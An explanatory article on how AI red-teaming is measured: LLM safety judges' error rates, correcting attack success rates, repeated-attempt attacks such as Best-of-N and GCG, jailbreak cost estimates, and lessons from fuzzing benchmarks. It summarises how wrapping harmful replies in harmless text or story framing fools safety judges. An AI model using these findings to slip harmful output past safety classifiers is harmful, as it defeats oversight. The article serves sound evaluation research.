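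The same judge model can give very different scores when its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

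Some versions asked the judge to examine each claim separately, and others asked for one overall verdict. Some gave it the role of an expert. But these differences mattered less than ordinary rewording. Among versions with the same structure and role, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20 points. One of the stricter versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

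The rewording also affected rankings. GLM-5 had a higher harmful-reply rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) but a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 versions, which suggests that large differences persist when the wording changes. Copyright was the topic most sensitive to wording, with a swing of almost 40 points, probably because people disagree about when a paraphrase becomes a copy. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

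Some changes that should affect the verdict have little effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their existing one. If the online shop's policy treats confirming a customer's home town as a leak, the shop can write this into the judge's instructions, but it would still need to check by hand that the judge applies the policy.

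### Replies produced under attack

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of harmful and harmless replies. Attacks can produce stranger replies, such as garbled text or answers that seem to comply but contain nothing useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges handle these replies, using 100 harmful requests, four target models and five ways of making the requests, from asking directly to optimised attacks. The researchers wrote 2,370 labels themselves and paid outside labellers for another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

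Four widely used judges averaged below 60% accuracy on a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold for counting a reply as harmful would not have helped much. JailJudge, for example, scored harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B higher than harmless ones only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the researchers chose those requests based on how accurately the judges had handled them.

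The title overstates the problem for an ordinary test run. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If 80% of the replies in a run are plain refusals, and the judge is right about all of these and 55% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 91%. That would look good in a validation report, but all its errors would be among the replies that determine the attack success rate.

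StrongREJECT also raised many false alarms. Of the 6,642 replies it flagged, people labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, by the paper's counts. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The labellers' standard for harm was not especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong.

False alarms matter most for attacks that use a judge to choose among many replies. Best-of-N, for example, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. With so many attempts, it is likely to find replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction.

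That correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but cannot restore successes that the judge missed. For the online shop, it would lower the reported 23% to 15%. The true rate was 20%, and the five-point difference comes from the ten leaks that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure such misses because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had marked as safe.

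*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in four judges, though on only 100 replies. WildGuard, the most accurate, missed 2% of the harmful replies and flagged 12% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful replies. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the replies in different styles, and a human annotator confirmed that this hardly ever changed whether they were harmful. When the replies read like stories, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%.

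Deliberate tampering had a larger effect. When the researchers placed harmless text before and after each reply, WildGuard failed to flag any of the harmful ones. They edited the replies directly, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a target model to write such text itself.

### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. With TPR for the judge's recall and FPR for its false-positive rate, the formula from the shop example can be rearranged as ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *s*, where *s* is again the true rate. Solving for *s* gives

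*s* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. For the shop, it gives (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.20, which matches the true rate of 20%.

The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose two tools attack the same assistant, each with its own judge.

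| | Reported ASR | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 55% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.60 | 42% |
| Tool B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 56% |

Tool B's true attack success rate is 14 points higher than Tool A's, but its measured rate is 15 points lower because each tool uses a different judge. Tool A's judge counts almost a third of failed attacks as successes. Tool B's judge almost never does this, but it misses three in ten real successes.

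A single accuracy figure is not enough for this correction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two targets both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected reported rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first target, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The judge's error rate is the same on both targets, but more of its errors on the first are false positives.

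### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. Even then, a small difference between the two rates magnifies every other error. For the shop's judge the difference is 0.65, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes about 1.5 points after correction. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set has a difference of only 0.10, so the same error becomes ten points. The corrected rate can even be negative if the judge flags less often than its false-positive rate predicts.

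Testers also have to estimate TPR and FPR from labelled replies, and they rarely have many. Suppose that in the example above each tool made 200 independent attempts, and people labelled 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies for each judge. The 95% margin of error on B's 14-point lead would be about 23 points, so the test would not show which tool is better. Labelling ten times as many replies would reduce the margin only to about 16 points, because 200 attempts are also too few. If each tool also made 2,000 attempts, the margin would fall to about 7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for corrected scores and a way to divide the labelling effort so that the interval is narrower.

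The uncorrected scores would have looked much more convincing than the corrected ones. They put A 15 points ahead, and with 200 attempts per tool, the margin of error on that lead is about 10 points, so a standard statistical test would have wrongly shown A to be better.

A judge's error rates can differ between kinds of reply, so labelling more replies of one kind doesn't help correct the scores for another. Testers may still want to measure the error rates once and apply them to every tool and target, because labelling is expensive. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench judge, a true success rate of 40% would appear as 48% for ordinary replies and 34% for replies written as stories. An attack that asks the target for a story would therefore look weaker than an equally effective attack that doesn't, and correcting both with the same error rates would not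 remove this false difference.

A judge's error rate can also vary between targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a case in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This rarely happened with other models, so Claude 2.1 would have seemed less safe than it was.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used exam questions instead of attacks to study how judge errors affect comparisons between models. On biology questions, the difference between TPR and FPR for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models put the weaker model ahead with high confidence. In simulations, this kind of correction was less accurate than no correction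 once the judge's quality differed enough between the two models.

If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula turns a reported rate of 0% into a true rate of 0%, whether the judge catches most successes or very few. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a judge's 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the cases. The judge in that study recognised only about a fifth of the types of failure.

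A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the replies from the run being scored. Suppose the shop's staff check 100 replies and find leaks in 18, while the judge flags 21, overstating the rate by three points. If the judge flags 23% of the remaining replies, the simplest version of the method subtracts those three points and gives 20%. Fiedler tested a refined version called PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts add little to the human labels. It was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was poor, but it needs new labels for every target. A comparison of four tools on ten applications would need 40 labelled samples, unless the testers can use oracles, as Zhou and colleagues did.

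## Attempts, budgets and chance

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even if the judge makes no errors. One tool may have had hundreds of attempts at each goal and the other only one, or the difference between the rates may be no larger than chance would produce.

### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026, a team at Microsoft likens an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Those rates describe the people in the trial, but they only estimate what doctors want to know, which is what would happen to future patients. Similarly, a researcher who calls one attack better than another is using two ASRs to estimate how often the attacks would succeed beyond the test.

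The quantity that the ASR estimates depends on the threat model, so the threat model must also include a definition of success and the goals attackers are likely to have. For the online shop, that quantity is different for a stranger who can send 50 messages than for a seller who can post a single review.

Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions, and a larger sample can't make up for failing either one. First, the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. In medicine, for example, three-year survival on one drug shouldn't be compared with two-year survival on another. Second, each ASR must measure its quantity validly, so the test goals have to resemble the attacker's real goals and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success.

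This argument applies only when an ASR is used as a measurement. If a team only wants to know whether its assistant can leak an address, one genuine leak is enough to show that it can, and the team doesn't need an ASR.

### One attempt against 392

The Microsoft team's main example is a study by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GuidedBench), who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues compared it with GCG, which uses a model's internal workings to compute a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%.

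Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack counted as a success if the judge found that reply harmful. GCG refined its attack string over 500 rounds but then collected only one reply. Generation Exploitation's 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single reply is.

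The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01), the chance that all 392 attempts (*k* = 392) fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The model will therefore count as broken about 98% of the time.

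| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* suggests a fairer test, which would count a success if any of 392 strings that GCG produced along the way worked.

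The formula applies to one goal at a time, so putting an average ASR into it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the average is 20%. If every goal has a 20% chance, 50 attempts at each will achieve almost all of them. But if a fifth of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do, the tool will achieve only that fifth, however many attempts it makes. Results from GreyZone, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, fall between these extremes. PyRIT succeeded in 25.4% of its runs. If its chance had been the same in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once in 58% of them after three runs. It did so in 15 of 46, or 33%.

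Repetition also produced most of the gain that Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings in Generation Exploitation. The Microsoft team repeated the experiment with 49 replies for every combination of request and setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests, but for others they raised it from almost zero to a small chance, and 49 attempts could then produce a success.

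### Repetition as a baseline

An attack should at least work better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they gave their baseline, the plain request with no attack, only one attempt. The Microsoft team gave the plain requests 50 attempts each on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best attack reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

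The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. With 50 attempts per goal, a judge with a false-positive rate of 2% would record at least one success for 64% of goals even if the model never complied. Current models may not give in so easily, either. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, gave seven models from 2026 its own requests about chemical weapons and explosives, ten times each and without an attack, and the models refused almost all of them.

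Another problem was that some of the requests didn't break the rules they were meant to break. Chu and colleagues had written 160 requests, each intended to violate a provider's usage rules, yet Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% when asked once, and another model complied with 52%. In a few categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. The adult-content requests included tips for using dating apps and an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, neither of which any provider's rules forbid. The Microsoft team checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering one would clearly have broken it, answering two clearly would not have, and seven were borderline. Several were only questions about whether the model was able to do something.

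A high ASR on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Such requests also make comparisons between topics less reliable, because one topic may have easier requests than another. The comparison between plain repetition and the 17 attacks is more reliable, since both used the same 160 requests.

Two studies that make the same number of attempts can still count success differently. Suppose a tool has five attack templates, and each works on a different two of ten goals. The ASR is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when any template works, but 20% if the study reports only the best single template. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found papers that used the name "Top-1" for both calculations. Many papers leave the calculation unclear, and readers can't redo it unless the researchers recorded every attempt.

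### What a fair budget could equalise

GCG had one scored attempt, but its 500 rounds of computation may well have required more processing than 392 ordinary replies. Whether it was at a disadvantage depends on whether the budget is measured in attempts or computation.

The simplest budget, which GreyZone used, is a limit on the number of messages sent to the target. It suits tests of a service that blocks users after a few suspicious messages, and it favours tools that use a lot of computation to plan each message. A token budget favours tools with ready-made prompts. A money budget favours tools with a cheap attacking model, and a time limit favours tools that send many attacks at once.

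GreyZone's published averages show how the choice matters. Dividing each tool's total use, including failed runs, by its number of successes gives its average use per verified violation.

| Tool | Tokens per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 48,000 | 7.9 minutes |
| Dreadnode | 73,000 (estimate) | 4.5 minutes |
| Promptfoo | 74,000 | 8.7 minutes |
| DeepTeam | 92,000 | 9.7 minutes |

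PyRIT is well ahead on tokens and Dreadnode on time, although Dreadnode's lead again depends on ZerePy.

The same reversal occurs between individual attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the arithmetic operations that each attack needs, including those of any attacking model. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, while JailBroken picks from eight fixed disguises. Against one version of the open model Tulu 3, PAIR succeeded on 75% of goals within ten queries and JailBroken on 67%. But to reach a 50% success rate, JailBroken needed an average of 41 trillion operations per goal, while PAIR needed 80 trillion. GCG needed 521 trillion, because each of its steps tests 128 candidate changes. PAIR also did better than JailBroken by queries but worse by computation against two of the Qwen models.

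*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for this kind of research, records queries, time and operations together. It also separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample replies to it, which matters when an attacker can reuse one prompt against thousands of targets. The project also found that fixing errors in how existing software split text into tokens raised GCG's ASR by up to 28%, with the same model and requests.

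Expert preparation, such as building PyRIT's attacks for the 2024 study or the adapters for GreyZone, is the hardest input to equalise. Allowing no preparation favours tools that work straight after installation, but if experts get a week to prepare, the results may depend more on the expert than on the tool.

Uneven budgets have skewed some comparisons of fuzzers, which test programs by feeding them generated inputs. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found eight with an uneven split of resources. One paper gave its new fuzzer twice as many processor cores as its rivals. Another gave every fuzzer the same number of program executions instead of the same time, which helped the slow ones. In four papers, the new fuzzer could analyse the program or prepare its inputs before the timed run began. The reviewers could not tell whether the split was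 fair in another 23 papers.

### Pricing a break

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model, so the budget is itself a result. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They ran the attacks in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, in five domains.

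An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Attacks that passed both stages were then tried on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that worked on at least 54 counted as universal jailbreaks. A single lucky reply has little effect on the result, because the same attack must succeed on many requests.

The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, the researchers estimate that an attacker using the same method would have to spend at least $14,200. They reason that a search with three expected successes would still find nothing about 5% of the time. The estimate is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on the two weaker models, so it mostly reflects the size of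 the search.

The dollar figures depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the attacker. An attacker who screens each attack on eight requests before testing it fully would spend a median of $164 per domain on Grok 4.5, compared with $925 without screening. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are $393 and about $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the order is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

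The order of the domains by cost is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the calculation with screening, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok 4.5 was jailbroken, at $206, and chemical weapons are the cheapest, at $102, probably because this calculation discounts near-duplicates and borderline attacks. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working "across every domain we tested". But by the technical report's definition, a universal jailbreak needs to work in only one domain, and no universal jailbreak worked in biology on Grok 4.5.

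Skill changed the results more than money did. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 attacks from the same building blocks. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the randomly assembled ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The prices exclude the expert's time and apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

FAR.AI designed the measure to compare models, but it could also compare tools if testers kept the model fixed and recorded each tool's cost per verified success. They would have to include attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost. Tools with an attacking model adapt in this way, so the $14,200 figure does not apply to them.

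### The software around the attacking model

Two tools can use the same attacking model and differ only in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and decides when to stop. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Lasso compared Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK with the open-source deepagents, keeping the model, prompt, tools and targets the same. The article reports that the harness can matter as much as the model. But TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) quotes Lasso's own summary of its 1,000 runs: "averaged over everything, the two harnesses look almost identical". The harnesses may still differ on particular targets, but some of those differences may be due to chance, since a tester who divides 1,000 runs into enough small groups will find gaps in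 some of them.

Better evidence comes from agents that do programming and other computer work, though it is mixed. *How good is your harness?* statistically separated the effects of harness and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If attacking agents behave similarly, a comparison with equal attempts could show almost no difference between two tools, while one with equal tokens would show a very large difference.

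### How much of GreyZone's gap could be chance

PyRIT succeeded in 35 of its 138 GreyZone runs (25.4%) and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%), a gap of 4.3 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.254 × 0.746 / 138 + 0.210 × 0.790 / 138) ≈ 0.051.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, here about 10 points, either side of the estimate. It runs from about −6 to +14, so the result is compatible with anything from DeepTeam being six points better to PyRIT being fourteen points better.

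But the runs are not independent, because each tool attacked every scenario three times. PyRIT's three runs had the same outcome in 39 of the 46 scenarios, all succeeding in eight and all failing in 31. A third run of a scenario that has already failed twice adds little information. For predicting how the tools would do on new scenarios of the same kind, PyRIT's 138 runs provide only as much information as about 54 independent runs, and so do DeepTeam's. Treating the scenario rather than the run as the unit of analysis widens the interval to between −12 and +20.

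Comparing the tools scenario by scenario further narrows the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Both tools attacked the same scenarios, so a hard scenario lowers both scores without affecting the difference. The tools had the same number of successes in 40 scenarios, PyRIT had more in five, and DeepTeam had more in one.

| Treatment of the runs | 95% interval for PyRIT's lead |
|---|---|
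| All runs independent | −5.6 to +14.3 points |
| Scenario as the unit, tools unpaired | −11.6 to +20.3 points |
| Scenario as the unit, tools paired | −0.5 to +9.2 points |

The paired interval makes the best use of the data, and it barely includes zero. It relies on an approximation that is doubtful when the tools differed on only six scenarios, but we can check the result exactly. If the tools were equally good, each of the six differences would be equally likely to favour either one. That gives 64 possible patterns, of which ten (about 16%) produce an overall gap of at least six successes in either direction. The results favour PyRIT but don't establish that it is better. Even this slightly overstates the case, because DeepTeam stands out only because it came last of four.

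Pairing greatly reduces the number of runs needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.3 points, testers would need nearly 1,500 independent runs per tool. With paired scenarios like GreyZone's, each run three times, they would need about 115 scenarios, or 345 runs per tool.

The order at the top was even less stable. PyRIT's score out of 46 stayed between 10.25 and 10.75 across the three repetitions, while Dreadnode's ranged from 8.50 to 12.50. PyRIT scored higher in two repetitions and Dreadnode in the third. A single run could have put Dreadnode ahead or behind by at least 1.75 points, although the three-run averages differ by only 0.08.

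Three failed attempts at a scenario are weak evidence that a tool cannot succeed at it. A tool that succeeds in half its attempts will fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, and zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. It is therefore unsurprising that Promptfoo failed three times on the takeover-memo scenario in the main test and then apparently succeeded in a separate run.

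### What fuzzing researchers learned about repetition

Fuzzers, like AI red-teaming tools, choose partly at random, and researchers have studied the consequences for longer in fuzzing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found a fault in every evaluation. More than half of the papers didn't report the number of runs, and most of those probably relied on a single run.

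To find out whether this mattered, the researchers compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version called AFLFast. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times on each program, for 24 hours per run. On the program nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Comparing only those two runs would have wrongly favored AFL, because the medians over 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. On another program, gif2png, the medians were 39 for AFL and 51 for AFLFast, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs each.

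The length of the test also affected the result. In one set-up on nm, AFLFast found a median of four crashes after six hours and AFL found none. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to eight. Both differences were statistically significant, so more runs would not have corrected the six-hour result. GreyZone's limit of ten messages could have a similar effect on tools that start slowly, and results at several budgets would show whether it does.

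Starting conditions could also reverse which tool ranks higher. A fuzzer works by altering a starting file, called a seed. When the seed for the video program FFmpeg was an empty file, AFL found a median of 383 crashes, and a simplified version of AFL found none. With a valid video as the seed, AFL found 102 and the simplified version found 5,000. For red-teaming tools, the equivalent of a seed is the description of the target and the example attacks that a tester supplies. A comparison that uses one description for every tool may favour the tool it suits best.

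Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues found that researchers had not followed much of this advice. Of the 150 papers they studied, 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% had fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Some of the papers that did use a test had too few runs to obtain a significant result. The usual choice, the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the results. Three results from each of two fuzzers can be ordered in 20 ways, and in two of these every result from one fuzzer beats every result from the other. This outcome therefore has a 10% probability by chance alone, above the usual 5% limit. With four runs each, the probability falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

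The same limit applies to comparing two tools by their scores in GreyZone's three repetitions. Even if one tool scored much higher in all three, this test could not confirm the difference. The scenario-by-scenario comparison avoids the problem because it has 46 pairs.

Repeating trials doesn't help if the experiment counts the wrong thing. Many fuzzing papers counted "unique" crashes, treating two crashes as different if the program had followed different paths. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 such crashes from one program, applied the developers' later repairs one by one, and found that nine repairs fixed all of them. The fuzzer AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find an additional bug. Schloegel and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer that was reported to find many more unique crashes than AFL on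 three programs. AFL had found four actual bugs in those programs, and MemLock had found three.

The 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may overstate the number of separate weaknesses in the same way. Timm and colleagues adjust one of their cost estimates to account for attacks that share building blocks. This is a reasonable start, but two attacks that share no building blocks can still exploit the same weakness, and checking for this requires knowing what the developer would have to repair.

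Another popular substitute is code coverage, the amount of a program's code that a fuzzer causes to run. Schloegel and colleagues, summarising the evidence, say that coverage is strongly correlated with bug-finding but may still be a poor substitute for it. Runs that reach very little code find very few bugs, which produces a correlation, but two good fuzzers with similar coverage may find quite different numbers of bugs. Böhme and colleagues, who examined the reliability of coverage in 2022, recommend measuring both coverage and bug-finding on at least ten real programs, with at least ten runs each. For red-teaming tools, the number of attack types or risk categories is a similar substitute, and garak's 190 probes do not show how many weaknesses it would find in the shop's assistant. Counting weaknesses directly requires targets whose flaws the testers already know, and Schloegel and colleagues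 note that suitable bugs are hard to find outside well-designed benchmarks.

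## Planted faults in software and how well they predicted real performance

Planting flaws in a program is the surest way to know some of the flaws it contains. A few researchers have checked whether the tools that did well on planted flaws also found flaws that programmers had made by accident, and often the tools didn't.

### Four ways to make an answer key

The US National Security Agency built its Juliet test suite from very small programs. For each type of weakness, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, the suite has a short flawed function and a fixed version that does the same job. Scripts generated many variants of each pair, for example by putting the flawed line inside a loop. The suite has 86,864 programs in C and Java and covers 118 types of weakness, according to *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016). Scoring is mechanical, since an alarm of the right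 type counts as a hit in the flawed function and a false alarm in the fixed one. A tool that reacts to any risky-looking command will flag both versions.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, applied the same idea to web applications. The version of its Benchmark that researchers now use has 2,740 small Java test cases covering 11 types of weakness. Of these test cases, 1,415 contain an exploitable flaw, and the other 1,325 look suspicious but are safe.

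Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built LAVA to insert bugs into real programs automatically. LAVA first runs a program on an ordinary input and tracks where each byte of that input goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, because changing them will not alter what the program does next. It then picks a later point in the run where a wrong value would do damage, and adds code that corrupts the value there if four of those bytes match a chosen constant. Finally, it recompiles the program and runs it on the original input with those four bytes changed. A crash confirms that the bug is real and that the changed input triggers it.

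The final check is necessary because many insertions fail. The team tested about 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 10% and 53% worked, depending on the program. But inserting a bug into the program *file* took only about 15 seconds, and the team estimated that it could add almost 400,000 working bugs across the four programs.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built *Magma* from bugs that programmers really made. They went through bug reports for seven widely used open-source programs, identified the changes that had fixed 118 bugs, and undid those changes in recent versions of the programs. Next to each bug they added a small check, which works like the oracles in GreyZone. It records the bug as reached when the program runs the faulty code, and as triggered when the data at that moment would cause the fault. For example, if the bug is a division by a number that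 can be zero, a fuzzer reaches it by making the program divide, but triggers it only when the number is zero.

In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated version of Magma with 127 bugs. Together the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43 of them. They ran the code containing the other 34 without triggering the faults, which shows how much code coverage can miss.

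### How the OWASP Benchmark scores a tool

The OWASP Benchmark's score is a tool's recall minus its false-positive rate. A tool that flags 1,132 of the 1,415 flawed cases and 265 of the 1,325 safe ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so it scores 60 out of 100. A tool that flags every case scores zero, because both rates are 100%. A tool that flags nothing also scores zero, and one that flags cases at random will score close to zero on average.

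Many researchers report the F1 score instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 gives much higher scores to indiscriminate tools. A tool that flags every case in the OWASP Benchmark has a precision of 52% (1,415 of 2,740) and a recall of 100%, which gives it an F1 of 68%. An F1 of 80% on this test set is therefore only 12 points better than flagging everything.

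Neither score shows what share of the tool's alarms a programmer would find correct. More than half of the OWASP cases contain a flaw, so 81% of the example tool's alarms are correct. If only one piece of code in a hundred contained a flaw, about 4% of its alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

### Realism, known answers and large numbers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised a series of comparisons called the Static Analysis Tool Expositions. The organisers wanted test cases that were realistic, had a known answer key, and were numerous enough for statistics. They could find test sets with any two of these properties, but none with all three. The fifth exposition therefore used three types of test case, as *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes.

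The four designs above face the same trade-off.

| Test set | Realism | Answer key | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Tiny generated programs | Complete for the intended flaws | 86,864 programs |
| OWASP Benchmark | Small invented cases | Complete for the intended flaws | 2,740 cases |
| LAVA-M, LAVA's main public test set | Real programs, artificial bugs | Planted bugs only | 2,265 bugs in four programs |
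| Magma (2020) | Real programs, real bugs | Reinserted bugs only | 118 bugs in seven programs |

Realistic answer keys are small because they take so much work to build. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues mention an earlier set of 14 carefully documented real bugs that took about six months to assemble. If a tool finds seven of 14 bugs, its true recall could be anywhere from 23% to 77%, whereas if it finds half of 1,415 bugs, the range is about 47% to 53%.

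Benchmarks built from real bugs also need maintenance. By 2025, changes to the underlying programs had broken 57 of the 138 bugs in Magma's previous version. Hazimeh and colleagues repaired most of them and dropped 11. Keeping the old programs would have avoided this work, but the benchmark would no longer have represented current software.

### The same Java tools on invented and real flaws

*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether benchmark scores carry over to real software. It compares seven free static analysers on the OWASP Benchmark and on 165 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs. Building the set of real vulnerabilities took 13.5 person-months, and checking the location of each flaw took three more.

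A tool got credit for finding a real vulnerability only if it raised an alarm in the right function and reported the right type of weakness. The researchers also ran each tool on the repaired program, where the alarm should disappear.

| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Real vulnerabilities found (of 165) | Still reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 16 |
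| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 4 |

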